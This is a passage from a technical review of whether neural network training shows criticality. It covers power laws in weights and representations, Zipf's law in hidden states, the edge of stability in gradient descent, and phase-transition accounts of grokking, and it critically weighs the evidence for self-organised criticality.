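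Two of their results count against this interpretation. At the percolation point of a random network, the largest cluster grows only as M^(2/3), so a cluster proportional to M suggests that the network is already well inside the connected phase. The transition also faded in larger networks, whereas a true phase transition gets sharper as the system grows. The early reorganisation is probably real, but it may be a feature of small networks rather than a critical point.

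The weights themselves followed a power law only later in training, and only in networks that converged. Liu and Wang reproduced this with a model that redistributes connection strength at random while reinforcing connections between strongly correlated neurons. Strong connections make neurons more correlated, which leads to larger gradients and still stronger connections. This rich-get-richer growth can produce power laws without a critical point. The model's exponent also depends on a probability that the modeller sets, and a value of 0.37 gave exponents similar to those of the trained networks. Martin and Hinrichs found Laplace-distributed weights in larger networks, which suggests that the power law may not be general.

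Liu and Wang connect the critical neurons to generalisation through the loss on individual examples. Training first lowers the loss on most images, then on the few that remain difficult. Eventually, every batch has a low loss in the same region of weight space, where the loss is flat. If test images share the key features of training images, their loss should be low in that region too, but this condition assumes much of what a theory of generalisation has to explain.

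Liu and Wang provide more direct evidence with a pruning experiment. For each digit, they extracted a core of roughly ten connections from a network with about 10,000. These cores had a slightly higher loss than the full network but better test accuracy. A few connections are evidently enough to recognise a digit, but this finding does not depend on the power law or the transition. The sizes of the cores followed a power law with exponent 1.5, which Liu and Wang compare to neuronal avalanches. However, they pooled cores from networks trained with different settings, and a core is a fixed set of connections rather than a cascade of activity.

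### How learning changes the spectrum of a representation

A representation also has a spectrum, whose eigenvalues give the variance of the hidden activity along each independent direction. Researchers usually plot these eigenvalues in order of size. In the visual cortex of mice, the kth largest eigenvalue is roughly proportional to 1/k. Eigenvalues proportional to k^(−a) correspond to a tail exponent of α = 1 + 1/a in Martin and Mahoney's notation, so a = 1 gives α = 2.

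Nakamuta and Teramae (2026), in *Learning Reshapes Power-Law Anisotropy in Internal Representations*, calculated how such a spectrum changes during training. They studied a very wide two-layer network without non-linear functions, which learns to reproduce a fixed linear map. The variance λ_k of the input in direction k falls as k^(−a), and the strength μ_k of the target map in the same direction falls as k^(−b). If only the first layer learns, the kth eigenvalue of the representation at time t is

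ρ_k = λ_k[v + (μ_k/c)(1 − e^(−cλ_k t))²],

where v is the initial variance of the weights and c is a constant. The first term comes from the input and the second from learning.

At the start, the spectrum has the input's exponent, a. Early in learning, the expression in round brackets is close to cλ_k t, so the learned term is proportional to λ_k³μ_k and has exponent 3a + b. Once the network has learned a direction, the exponential vanishes and the exponent becomes a + b. With a = b = 1, the exponent can therefore rise from 1 towards 4 and then fall to 2. If both layers learn substantially, the final exponent is a + b/2, or 1.5 in this example. Directions in which the target is weak keep the exponent a, and so does the whole spectrum in the "lazy" regime, where the weights barely move from their initial values. In simulations of a non-linear network, the exponent also changed from a to a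 + b over a limited range of directions.

These power laws come from the data and the task, not from a critical point, and the exponent depends on how far training has progressed. The same calculation could also explain heavy-tailed weights. Dividing ρ_k by λ_k gives the eigenvalues of the first weight matrix, which are v + μ_k/c after learning. The large eigenvalues fall as k^(−b), so their tail exponent α is 1 + 1/b. A target with b = 1 would give α = 2, the supposedly critical value.

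The calculation assumes that data is unlimited and that the input's main directions line up with the task's. It is unclear how well real networks meet the second condition. Inheritance from the input alone cannot explain the mouse data, because Nakamuta and Teramae note that the cortical power law persists when experimenters remove the corresponding structure from the images.

### From Zipf's law to a critical point

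A different kind of power law describes how often each hidden state occurs. If each neuron in a layer is treated as either on or off, every input produces a pattern, and some patterns are more common than others. Mora and Bialek treat Zipf's law, in which the r-th most common pattern has a probability proportional to 1/r, as a sign of criticality.

In equilibrium physics, a state's probability falls exponentially with its energy, so defining E = −ln P converts any set of probabilities into energies. The rank of a state is the number of states at least as probable, and in a large system the logarithm of this rank is the entropy S at the state's energy. Under Zipf's law, S equals E plus a constant. The heat capacity, which measures how strongly the energy responds to temperature, is inversely proportional to the curvature of S as a function of E. Because this function is a straight line under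 Zipf's law, its curvature is zero and the heat capacity is infinite, as it can be at a critical point.

Changing the temperature from 1 to T raises every probability to the power 1/T, so the state of rank r gets a weight of r^(−1/T). If T is below 1, the sum of these weights converges and a few common states hold most of the probability. If T is above 1, the sum grows without limit as more states are added, and rare states dominate. The original system, at T = 1, is on the boundary between these two cases. But this temperature is a mathematical device that no experimenter has varied, so the argument does not identify a physical control parameter.

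Oprisa and Toth (2017), in *Criticality & Deep Learning I*, searched for this and other power laws in three networks trained on CIFAR-10: an ordinary feed-forward network, a convolutional network, and an autoencoder, which learns to reproduce its input from a hidden layer of 500 neurons. Only the autoencoder's pattern frequencies followed a roughly straight, though truncated, line on logarithmic axes. They found no power law in the feed-forward network's weights.

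Oprisa and Toth judged the lines by eye, and their sample was small. CIFAR-10 has 60,000 images, while a layer of 500 on–off neurons has more than 10^150 possible patterns. They also tried to impose a power law by building a module in which new nodes were more likely to connect to nodes that already had many links. Learning in these networks was very unstable, so a power law in the connections is evidently not enough to make a network learn well.

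### Zipf's law without tuning

Matteo Marsili and colleagues have proposed that Zipf's law marks a representation that is as informative as possible. They distinguish resolution, the entropy of the hidden state, from relevance, the entropy of how often that state occurs. They reason that a sample gives no grounds for distinguishing between states that occur equally often. For example, if eight inputs are split evenly among four states, resolution is 2 bits and relevance is zero. If the states instead contain 4, 2, 1 and 1 inputs, resolution falls to 1.75 bits and relevance rises to 1.5 bits.

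Maximising relevance at a fixed resolution makes the number of states that occur k times proportional to k^(−1−μ), where μ depends on the chosen resolution. Zipf's law is the case μ = 1, where giving up one bit of resolution gains one bit of relevance. As in the entropy theories of weight updates, the power law arises from maximising an entropy while fixing the average of a logarithm. This could explain why a good representation might obey Zipf's law, but it does not imply that a representation obeying the law is good.

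In *Zipf's law and criticality in multivariate data without fine-tuning*, David Schwab, Ilya Nemenman and Pankaj Mehta proved that Zipf's law can arise much more easily. As with brain recordings, an unrecorded variable shared by the neurons is enough, provided that they respond to it independently and it varies widely enough. For each value of the variable, the neurons produce a typical set of patterns. If the set contains e^(Ns) patterns, where N is the number of neurons and s depends on the variable, each pattern has a probability of about e^(−Ns), so probability is inversely related to the number of patterns. As the variable changes, the system moves along the straight line relating entropy to energy.

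For example, suppose that 100 neurons switch on independently with the same probability p, and that p is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 for each input. All numbers of active neurons are then equally likely, so a particular pattern with n active neurons has probability 1/(101 × C), where C is the number of patterns with n active neurons. There are about 31 million times as many patterns with 20 active neurons as with 10, and each is less likely by the same factor. If p were fixed at 0.1, a pattern with 20 active neurons would be about 3.5 billion times less likely than one with 10, and the relation would fail.

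In an autoencoder, the shared variable could be the brightness or contrast of an image, which affects many hidden neurons at once. Oprisa and Toth cite the proof as agreeing with their result, but it also means that the result can be explained without a critical point. One could test this explanation by comparing pattern frequencies for images of equal brightness and contrast. If the power law disappeared, the shared variable would be the likely cause. Repeating the original measurement in an autoencoder with random weights would show whether training is needed to produce the law.

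## Gradient descent at the edge of stability

During training, the sharpness of the loss, which is its curvature in the most curved direction, often rises to the value at which gradient descent becomes unstable, and stays there. This regime is called the edge of stability. It concerns the steps that weights take, unlike the edge of chaos, which concerns signals passing through fixed weights. Sharpness is better understood than most of the power laws in trained weights, for which nobody has identified a control parameter with a known critical value.

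### The stability limit

Near a minimum, the loss along one direction is roughly a parabola, ½λx², where x is the distance from the minimum and λ is the curvature. Its slope is λx, so a step with learning rate η gives

x_next = x − ηλx = (1 − ηλ)x.

The distance shrinks only if 1 − ηλ is between −1 and 1, which for positive λ requires λ to be below 2/η. At η = 0.01 the limit is 200. A curvature of 190 gives a factor of −0.9, so each step overshoots the minimum but lands slightly closer to it, and after 20 steps the distance is 12 per cent of its starting value. A curvature of 210 gives a factor of −1.1, and after 20 steps the distance is almost seven times its starting value.

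A network has many such directions, the eigenvectors of the Hessian (the matrix of second derivatives of the loss). On a quadratic loss, gradient descent moves along each direction independently, so the largest eigenvalue, called the sharpness, determines whether training is stable. The traditional advice was therefore to keep η below 2 divided by the sharpness, which guarantees that every step lowers the loss.

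### Sharpness rises to the limit

In *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* (2021), Cohen, Kaur and colleagues showed that successful training with full-batch gradient descent routinely breaks this rule. In one experiment, a tanh network with two hidden layers of 200 neurons learned 5,000 CIFAR-10 images at η = 0.01. Its sharpness climbed steadily to 200, a rise they call progressive sharpening. The weights then began to oscillate further with each step along the sharpest direction, and after about 215 steps the loss spiked. On a quadratic loss the weights would have diverged, but here the loss kept falling, though unevenly, while the sharpness hovered at or just above 200.

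Cutting the learning rate shows that the limit was holding the sharpness down. When Cohen and colleagues reduced η from 2/200 to 2/300 after 6,000 steps, the sharpness immediately started to rise again and stopped only at the new limit of 300.

Training can be very slow if it avoids the edge. When VGG, a larger image network, was trained with steps small enough to stay stable throughout, its sharpness rose from 6.3 to 2,227.6. Staying stable required η below 0.0009 and at least 16,622 iterations, whereas training at η = 0.16 took 329.

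The same behaviour appeared in convolutional networks, in a small transformer, and in training with momentum, where each step carries over part of the previous one. Standard momentum that carries over 90 per cent raises the limit at η = 0.01 from 200 to 380, and the sharpness rises to the higher limit. But sharpening is weaker in wide or shallow networks and on easy tasks. With cross-entropy loss, the sharpness usually drops at the end of training, when the network assigns high probability to its answers.

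*A Journey to the Edge of Stability* (Lee and Lee, 2026) separated the contributions of the network and the training algorithm to the rise in sharpness. Lee and Lee trained from the same starting weights with ten algorithms and learning rates from one ten-millionth upwards. After they corrected for how much each algorithm amplifies a steady gradient, the sharpness curves almost coincided until each run approached its own limit. The network and task therefore drive the rise, and the algorithm determines where it stops. At the lowest learning rates the sharpness ended below its starting value, so progressive sharpening did not occur in every run. Every run had 200,000 steps, and the slowest ones may have ended before sharpening began.

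### Where the negative feedback comes from

Suppose the weights jump back and forth between two points at displacements x and −x from the floor of a valley. If L is the loss on the floor and S is the sharpness, the average loss at the two points is about L + ½Sx². Descending this average lowers S as well as L, so the oscillation pushes the weights towards a flatter part of the valley, and the push grows with x². A quadratic loss has no such feedback because its curvature is the same everywhere.

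Damian, Nichani and Lee (2023), in *Self-Stabilization*, derived the feedback from the cubic term in an expansion of the loss. Let y be the amount by which the sharpness exceeds 2/η. Then

x_next = −(1 + ηy)x

y_next = y + η(α − ½βx²),

where α measures how strongly ordinary descent raises the sharpness, and β how steeply the sharpness varies with the weights. With η = 0.01, and α = 100 and β = 20,000 chosen for illustration, the four stages are:

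1. Progressive sharpening: x is tiny, so the sharpness rises by ηα, or 1 per step.
2. Blow-up: the sharpness passes 200 and the oscillation starts to grow. At a sharpness of 210 it grows by 10 per cent per step.
3. Self-stabilisation: once x exceeds √(2α/β), or 0.1, the feedback is stronger than the sharpening. At x = 0.2 the sharpness falls by 3 per step.
4. Return to stability: the sharpness drops below 200 and the oscillation shrinks. When x is below 0.1 again, sharpening resumes.

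These equations are closely related to the predator–prey equations of ecology. To a good approximation, x and y follow a closed cycle whose size depends on their starting values. Meanwhile, the weights keep moving downhill in other directions. The overall path is close to that of an algorithm that lowers the loss while keeping the sharpness at or below 2/η, which explains why lowering the learning rate η lets the sharpness rise.

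The theory assumes progressive sharpening instead of explaining it. It also allows only one unstable direction, although Cohen and colleagues found that the next few eigenvalues level off near 2/η too.

### Newer accounts of the threshold

Self-stabilisation explains why the sharpness stays near 2/η, but not why training reaches that value from any starting point. Litman (2026), in *The Origin of Edge of Stability*, addresses this with an exact formula for the change in loss over one step:

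L_next − L = −½d²(2/η − r),

where d is the length of the step and r is a weighted average of the curvature along it. Adding up all the steps gives

sum of d²(2/η − r) = 2 × (total fall in the loss).

The loss has a lower limit, so if the weights keep moving and the sum of d² grows without limit, the average of r, weighted by d², must approach 2/η. For example, if η = 0.01 and the loss falls from 2 to zero, this average is 190 when the sum of d² is 0.4, and 199 when the sum is 4.

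Litman's result shows that a run that never settles must have an average curvature of 2/η along its steps. The result depends heavily on the condition that the weights keep moving. On a parabola with a curvature of 50, for example, each step at η = 0.01 is half as long as the last, so the sum of d² stays finite, and the curvature remains 50, below 2/η = 200. Why neural networks sharpen is still unknown, as Gan (2026) acknowledges in *A Bifurcation Theory Framework for Gradient Descent on the Edge of Stability*.

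Gan treats the threshold as a flip bifurcation, the point at which a system that used to settle at one state starts alternating between two. A simple example is the loss ½(ab − 1)², which has only two weights. Its minima form the curve ab = 1, and the sharpness at each minimum is a² + b². Just above the threshold, the weights jump back and forth across the curve while drifting along it towards a = b = 1, where the sharpness is lowest. Gan proves that, under some conditions, training converges if it starts near such a minimum whose sharpness is at the threshold. The main condition is that a quantity calculated from the third and fourth derivatives of the loss is positive, which keeps the jumps from growing without limit. Experiments suggest that practical networks meet this condition, but no theory explains why.

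*Edge Flow* (Marion, 2026) describes the same motion in continuous time, using the centre, direction and size of the oscillation. The size changes at the rate (S − 2/η)x, and the centre follows the average of the gradients at the two ends. The model reproduces the loss spikes of a vision transformer (a transformer that classifies images) and the way its sharpness overshoots the limit and then settles in ever smaller swings. The simpler equations produce closed cycles, which never settle. The sharpness has time to climb past the limit because the oscillation grows from almost nothing. Marion found that the feedback acts sooner when the oscillation starts larger.

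### Training on random batches

Most networks train on random batches, and their sharpness usually levels off below 2/η or does not level off at all. In *Edge of Stochastic Stability*, Andreyev and Beneventano (2024) instead measured Batch Sharpness, which is the curvature of each batch's loss along that batch's gradient, averaged over batches with more weight on larger gradients. In networks trained on CIFAR-10, Batch Sharpness rose to 2/η and hovered there for a range of batch sizes and learning rates, while ordinary sharpness stayed lower, especially with small batches.

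Random batches keep the weights moving even in a flat region, so oscillation alone does not show that SGD is at an edge of stability. To tell the two cases apart, Andreyev and Beneventano increased the learning rate or reduced the batch size during training. The weights only oscillated more widely if Batch Sharpness had not yet reached 2/η, but once it had, the same change threw them out of their valley, which is called a catapult. Smaller catapults also occur without intervention, when several unusually sharp batches come in a row.

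Liao, Kolomvaki and Kyrillidis (2026), in *SGD at the Edge of Stability*, calculated how far noise lowers the ordinary sharpness. For the sharpness to hold steady, the average of x² must be 2α/β. Noise adds η²σ² to this average at every step, where σ² is the variance of the gradient noise along the sharpest direction. The steps must therefore shrink x slightly to compensate, and the sharpness settles below the limit by

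ηβσ²/(4α).

With the values used above and σ² = 20, the gap is 10 and the sharpness settles at 190. Doubling the batch size roughly halves σ² and therefore the gap. The derivation treats x and y as independent, but Liao and colleagues report that its predictions match measurements on several types of network.

The cortex has an almost identical balance. If m is the factor by which each step multiplies x, then m² = 1 − η²σ²/(average x²). This has the same form as σ = 1 − h/A, where σ is instead the branching parameter, h is outside input and A is activity. In both cases, feedback fixes the level of activity, and input or noise then determines how far the system stays below its threshold.

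### Comparison with the sandpile

| | Sandpile | Full-batch gradient descent |
|---|---|---|
| Slow drive | Added grains | Progressive sharpening |
| Threshold | More than three grains on a site | Sharpness of 2/η |
| Release | Toppling | Growing oscillation, which lowers the sharpness |
| Return | Sites fall below the threshold | Sharpness falls below 2/η and the oscillation shrinks |
| Size of events | Power law, with a cut-off that grows with the grid | Cycles of a fixed size in the simplest theory |

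The programmer chooses the learning rate, which sets the sharpness threshold, but does not choose the sharpness itself, so this is not tuned criticality. Similarly, the designer of a sandpile model chooses the number of grains at which a site topples, and the pile organises itself whatever that number is.

The evidence for self-organisation is strong by the standards of this field. Sharpness rises to the limit from below and follows the limit when it moves. It can also fall to the limit from above. Tamamori (2026), in *Information Geometric Self-Organization at the Edge of Stability*, trained networks that store patterns as memories, using three learning rates with limits of 40, 20 and 10. The sharpness started above 50, and in each case it fell and then oscillated just below the limit. But after 30 to 40 epochs it fell further and training became smooth, so a network stays at the edge only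 while something keeps pushing the sharpness up.

Whether the edge is also critical depends on what "critical" means. At a sharpness of exactly 2/η, a small disturbance along the sharpest direction neither grows nor shrinks, so its growth exponent is zero, as at a critical point. Litman also shows that in two-layer linear networks the oscillation grows continuously from zero, as the square root of the distance past the threshold, which is also how many continuous phase transitions begin.

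But the two-weight loss also has these features, and it is far too small to have collective phases. A sandpile's critical density is well below the threshold of a single site and depends on how avalanches spread, whereas the sharpness goes to the threshold itself. Gradient descent therefore organises itself to a marginal state, on the boundary between stable and unstable steps. That state is critical in the sense used in bifurcation theory, but the evidence does not show self-organised criticality of the kind found in a sandpile.

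Showing that training at the edge of stability is a case of self-organised criticality would require evidence of scale-free avalanches. One could record the sizes of loss spikes or drops in sharpness in networks of several widths and check whether the cut-off in the size distribution grows with width as finite-size scaling predicts. Networks with many Hessian eigenvalues near 2/η are the best candidates, because instability in one direction might set off instability in others. *Optimization on multifractal loss landscapes* (Ly and Gong, 2025) comes closest to a scale-free account. Its model reproduces the edge of stability without fine-tuned parameters, but it assumes a loss with structure on many scales, so scale-free behaviour in the model would not show that training creates that behaviour.

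### Sharpness and generalisation

The usual argument that flat minima generalise better is that a small shift between the training and test losses should matter less there. Small batches and large learning rates, which often improve test accuracy, also lower the sharpness, and algorithms designed to find flat minima have performed well. However, Cohen and colleagues explicitly did not claim that sharpness, as they define it, is connected to generalisation.

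One objection is that sharpness can change while the network's function stays the same. Suppose the network in the two-weight example multiplies its input by a and then by b. The weights (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) give the same output for every input, but the sharpness is 2 at the first and about 100 at the second. Drifting from the second to the first at the edge of stability would make the minimum about fifty times flatter without changing any prediction.

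Measures that correct for such rescaling have given mixed results. *Conflicting Biases at the Edge of Stability* (2025) describes experiments in which one corrected measure had no notable correlation with generalisation, and in several cases sharper minima generalised better. *An accurate flatness measure to estimate the generalization performance of CNN models* (2026) cites evidence that another corrected measure, relative flatness, consistently predicts generalisation even in grokking, where test accuracy rises long after the network has fitted its training data.

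Sharpness can also reflect what a network has learned. Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis (2025), in *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima*, found that a tighter boundary between two classes can make a minimum sharper even when the network generalises perfectly. Networks at relatively flat minima can also generalise poorly. *Large Learning Rates Impair Length Generalization* (2026) tested whether recurrent networks could keep predicting beyond the length of their training sequences. Every run at the edge of stability failed despite reaching a relatively flat minimum, while two runs just outside the edge came close to a Kalman predictor, a standard method for such problems.

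The largest eigenvalue may contain too little information to predict the gap between training and test performance. Shoham and Mor-Yosef (2025), in *Flatness After All?*, instead use a soft rank of the Hessian, roughly the number of directions with substantial curvature. It estimates the gap well unless the network is overconfident. Tuci, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization at the Edge of Stability*, prove a limit on the worst-case gap that also depends on the whole spectrum. They treat training as wandering over a set of weights and calculate the set's effective dimension from how much a step stretches or shrinks each direction.

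Tuci and colleagues describe this wandering as chaotic, whereas Damian and colleagues call the dynamics "far from being chaotic". Ghosh, Kwon and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of Deep Matrix Factorization Beyond the Edge of Stability*, found that deep linear networks can alternate between two states just past the edge and become chaotic further on. Tuci and colleagues' measure cannot show whether the wandering is chaotic, because it takes the greatest stretching anywhere in the set. If the sharpness alternates between 210 and 190 at η = 0.01, the greatest stretching is 1.1, but two steps together multiply a disturbance along a fixed direction by 0.99, so the disturbance slowly dies out.

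The edge of stability may affect generalisation mainly through which examples a network learns. Kwag, Ganesh and colleagues (2026), in *Edge of Stability Selectively Shapes Learning Across the Data Distribution*, trained a network to tell cars from trucks. When its sharpness reached 2/η, they continued one copy at the same learning rate η and moved another away from the edge by halving the rate. They compared the copies when the learning rate multiplied by the number of steps was equal for both. The copy at the edge had a lower loss on mislabelled images and on artificial outliers, made by exaggerating the difference between the two classes. The other copy did better on typical images and on those near the class boundary.

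The outliers benefited because their gradients lined up with the sharpest direction. When Kwag and colleagues moved the outliers equally far in random directions, the alignment collapsed and most of the advantage disappeared. With cross-entropy loss, the gradients of the outliers shrank as the network learned them, and only the mislabelled images still benefited. The effect also weakened as the number of classes grew. Preliminary results suggest that learning unusual examples sooner could help a network on unusual test data, but learning wrong labels sooner is more likely to harm it.

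## Sudden generalisation and cascades in the gradient

Training at the edge of stability affects which examples a network learns first. In some tasks, a network quickly learns all its training examples but takes far longer to answer new ones correctly. *Grokking* (Power, Burda and colleagues, 2022) gave this delayed jump in test accuracy its name. Many physicists describe the jump as a phase transition. Ping Wang, a physicist in Beijing, has looked for avalanches in the gradient during the jump.

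### Learning a table of sums

The standard task is modular addition. The network receives two whole numbers below a prime p and must output the remainder when their sum is divided by p. With p = 97, 90 + 10 gives 3, and the full table has 97², or 9,409, entries. The network trains on some of them and has to fill in the rest. It receives each number as an arbitrary symbol, so it can either memorise entries or find the rule.

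Power and colleagues trained small transformers on this and similar tables. In their most extreme example, modular division, training accuracy was nearly perfect within 1,000 steps, but test accuracy barely improved until about 100,000 steps and took almost a million to catch up. Such delays occurred when training data was scarce. When the training set contained 25 to 30 per cent of the entries in a table of permutations, removing another 1 per cent increased the median time to generalise by 40 to 50 per cent. With weight decay, the networks needed less than half as much data to generalise as with most other changes to training.

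Sudden generalisation is compared to a phase transition because the network changes abruptly from memorising to generalising, and because a few quantities, such as the amount of data, determine which it does. But a steep curve from one network does not establish a phase transition, which should get sharper as the system grows. Self-organised criticality also needs a continuous transition, because only that kind has a critical point. Physicists call an abrupt change, like the boiling of water at ordinary pressure, a first-order transition.

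Grokking also depends on the designer's choices. Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (*Omnigrok*, 2022) produced it on image, language and molecule tasks, and eliminated it on arithmetic tasks.

### Spilling the gradient

Wang (2026), in *Dimensional Criticality at Grokking Across MLPs and Transformers*, adapted the Olami–Feder–Christensen model of earthquakes, in which a block under too much stress slips and passes some of the stress to its neighbours. The probe works as follows:

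1. Record the gradient on one batch. It has N entries, one for each weight, and they can be positive or negative.
2. Set a threshold that the largest tenth of the entries exceed in absolute size.
3. Place the entries on the nodes of a fixed random graph. Nodes have four links on average, and a few have many more.
4. Let every entry above the threshold keep 70 per cent of its value and share the other 30 per cent equally among its neighbours.
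5. Repeat step 4 with the same threshold until no entry exceeds it, or for 20 rounds. The cascade's size is the total number of spills.
6. Find the largest cascade in each epoch, s_max, for networks of several sizes, and fit s_max ∝ N^D.

Suppose the threshold is 1 and an entry of 1.2 has four neighbours. It keeps 0.84 and gives each neighbour 0.09. A neighbour at 0.95 rises to 1.04 and spills in the next round, while one at −0.95 moves to −0.86, further from the threshold.

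The exponent D is the cascade dimension. When N doubles, the largest cascade doubles if D = 1, grows 2.17-fold if D = 1.12, and grows 1.89-fold if D = 0.92. Networks of different sizes grokked between epochs 29 and 3,000, so Wang aligned the runs by their grokking epochs before fitting D.

For modular addition with p = 59, Wang used transformers of six sizes, from 6,635 to 115,003 weights. D averaged 1.12 ± 0.02 before grokking and 0.92 ± 0.02 after. It crossed 1 in a similar way for p = 47. In runs that never generalised, D stayed above 1. The values of D in the two groups separated 100 to 200 epochs before the successful runs grokked. At epoch 100, D was about 1.02 in the successful group and 1.75 in the other.

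D moved in the opposite direction in the XOR task, where the network must output 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. In a companion study, *Grokking as Dimensional Phase Transition in Neural Networks* (Wang, 2026), D rose from 0.90 to 1.20 as networks with 81 to 2,001 weights learned the task. Wang proposes that D = 1 is a critical state that attracts both kinds of network from opposite sides.

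### What the cascade dimension measures

Wang imposes the graph and the spilling rule. Ordinary training has no step in which one weight's gradient spills into another's, so the cascades are the probe's response to a gradient, not events in the network. In the XOR study, the spilled gradient also fed into the weight updates and changed their direction by about 30 degrees. Wang later kept the probe out of training, which changed D near the transition by up to 0.14 in modular addition and 0.11 in XOR. The probe therefore probably does not create the trend, but a shift of 0.14 is larger than the distance of either modular-addition average from 1.

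The threshold also makes a value of D near 1 almost inevitable. About a tenth of the entries spill in the first round whatever the gradient looks like, so a cascade has at least about N/10 spills, whereas a sandpile avalanche starts at a single site. Wang presents finite-size scaling as further evidence of criticality because the cut-off in cascade size grows as N^1.02, but the first round alone would make it grow roughly in proportion to N. The informative quantity is D − 1, which describes how the number of spills per weight changes with network size. From the smallest transformer to the largest, spills per weight rise by about 41 per cent before grokking and fall by about 20 per cent after it. These changes are measurable, but the largest transformer is only 17 times the size of the smallest.

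Uncorrelated random gradients also give D = 1 on every type of graph Wang tried. Wang therefore treats D crossing 1, rather than D equalling 1, as the sign of criticality. But the value that noise produces is not necessarily a boundary between phases. Wang calls D above 1 "supercritical" and D below 1 "subcritical", although D does not measure whether a disturbance grows or dies out.

The networks also do not behave as if D = 1 attracted them, since they pass through it and end up at 0.92 or 1.20. In modular addition, D had already fallen to 0.89 at the grokking epoch. Wang describes the XOR transition as a "brief critical reorganization rather than sustained criticality", which fits both tasks better. The early connectivity transition that Liu and Wang reported was also temporary. To show self-organised criticality, training would have to hold D at a critical value and restore it after a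 disturbance.

Wang attributes changes in D to correlations between the gradients of different weights. However, the random graph's links do not correspond to connections in the neural network, so the cascades may mostly reflect how much the gradient entries differ in size. *Finite-Size Gradient Transport in Large Language Model Pretraining* (Wang and Du, 2026) tested this for language models by shuffling the entries among the nodes. In the family with actual gradients available, shuffling hardly affected how cascade duration changed with network size. The same test on the modular-addition gradients would show whether the fall in D depends on correlations.

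The early separation between successful and unsuccessful runs is not yet a practical warning either. D describes a family of networks of different sizes, so nobody can calculate it for a single run. The unsuccessful group also included every available width, while the successful group included six chosen widths. The comparison at epoch 100 does not align the runs, so it may mix networks that have already grokked with ones that have not.

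XOR has only four input patterns, and the network trains on all of them, so the jump occurs when it fits its training data and is not grokking in the usual sense. In modular addition, the network fitted its training data long before the jump. This difference, or the different tasks and architectures, could explain why the two crossings go in opposite directions, without any shared critical state.

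### First-order or continuous

Bi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking as a Falsifiable Finite-Size Transition*, argue that the number of weights is a poor measure of system size because changing it also changes the kind of model. They therefore varied the prime p and kept the transformer design fixed. Their control parameter was the fraction of the table used for training. To measure the state of the trained network, they compared the variance of its hidden activity along the five strongest directions with the variance along all the others.

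With larger primes, this measure changed more sharply as the training fraction increased. For a statistic based on the measure's spread over 50 runs, the curves for different primes crossed near the same fraction, between 0.39 and 0.42, as curves for different system sizes do at a phase transition. The peak variation between runs also kept growing as the primes got larger. In the denser of two sets of experiments, a power law fitted this growth about 4,400 times better than a curve that levels off, on a standard measure of relative likelihood. These results are better evidence of a transition than Wang's, although the comparison of fits used only six primes, from 149 to 397, and one alternative to the power law.

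The type of transition remains unclear. For the two largest primes, the statistic became negative, which can indicate a first-order transition. But if two phases coexisted, the runs should have divided into two distinct groups, and they did not. Even if the transition is continuous, the criticality would be tuned, because the experimenter chooses the training fraction. *Weight Decay Regimes in Grokking Transformers* (2026) describes a related test on transformers with up to 85 million weights, with weight decay as the control parameter. The test covered only three values of weight decay, too few for a full finite-size analysis.

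Theories of grokking disagree about the type of transition too. Žunkovič and Ilievski (2022), in *Grokking phase transitions in learning local rules with gradient descent*, solved two simple models and derived exact critical exponents. Rubin, Seroussi and Ringel (2023), in *Grokking as a First Order Phase Transition in Two Layer Networks*, instead predict an abrupt change in individual neurons. With little data, every neuron's weights fluctuate around a state unrelated to the rule. With enough data, some neurons jump to a state that matches a feature of the rule while others remain in the original state, like droplets forming in vapour. With still more data, all the neurons match the feature. The theory describes networks that have trained to equilibrium, so it is better suited to explaining how much data grokking requires than how long it takes.

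*A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) also describes a first-order switch. If two solutions fit the training data equally well, Bayesian learning favours the one with more nearby weight settings that work almost as well. This preference strengthens with more data, so the favoured solution can change suddenly at a particular amount of data.

*Noise-Driven Escape from Metastable Phases explains Grokking in Deep Neural Networks* (Ersoy and Wiesner, 2026) attributes the delay to networks getting stuck in a worse solution. Ersoy and Wiesner studied a linear network with 170 weights, in which weight decay creates a barrier between a solution that uses one feature of the data and a better one that uses two. Networks that started from random weights found the better solution in about 10 epochs. Networks placed in the one-feature solution stayed there for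 about 5,500 epochs and then escaped abruptly. The logarithm of the escape time rose in proportion to batch size divided by learning rate, as expected if batch noise pushes the network over the barrier.

This shows that trapping can produce a long delay and a sudden jump, but not that it causes ordinary grokking. Power and colleagues used no weight decay in their most extreme example, so weight decay could not have created a barrier there. In *Scaling and Renormalization in Neural Networks*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained 30 networks without batch noise, using the whole training set at every step, and all 30 grokked. Ersoy and Wiesner also cite a rival account by Zhang, Shang and colleagues, who found no entropy barrier and compared grokking to the slow relaxation of glass.

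Chen and colleagues use renormalisation to describe grokking in modular addition with p = 97. They calculate how strongly the loss couples each pair of hidden neurons and arrange the neurons in a line so that strongly coupled ones are close together. They then merge neighbours in pairs, measure how the average couplings change, and derive five critical exponents from those changes. Direct estimates agree with these exponents to within 1 to 10 per cent.

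The agreement is striking, but the physical analogy is loose. Merging neighbours makes most sense when interactions are local, but in their line of neurons the closest pairs are only 2.1 times as strongly coupled as the most distant ones. One of the two factors by which merging changes the couplings is negative, whereas in the standard theory both would be positive powers of 2. Chen and colleagues use the variance between runs in the weights' total squared size as a proxy for susceptibility, and this variance peaks near the transition. Such a peak would also occur if every run followed the same smooth curve at slightly different times, and their runs reached 99 per cent test accuracy at different epochs, from 170 to 182. All the networks had 500 hidden neurons, so the experiment cannot show whether the peak grows with network size.

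### Delayed generalisation in language models

Language models usually see each piece of training text about once, and their developers test them on different tasks, so grokking is harder to define. Li, Fan and Zhou (2025), in *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, examined ten saved copies of OLMoE, a model with seven billion weights that sends each token through a few of its many subnetworks. They matched groups of training texts with similar benchmark questions. In the groups they examined, accuracy on the questions rose after the loss on the texts had levelled off, with longer delays for texts the model learned later. They call this local grokking because it happens at different times for different groups.

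The sudden rises are partly a product of the grouping. Li and colleagues sorted the questions by when the model began to answer them reliably, so each group's accuracy had to rise at about that step. Muckatira, Shivagunde and colleagues (*A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models*, 2026) also object that Li and colleagues fine-tuned each copy before testing it, so the delay may not come from pretraining alone.

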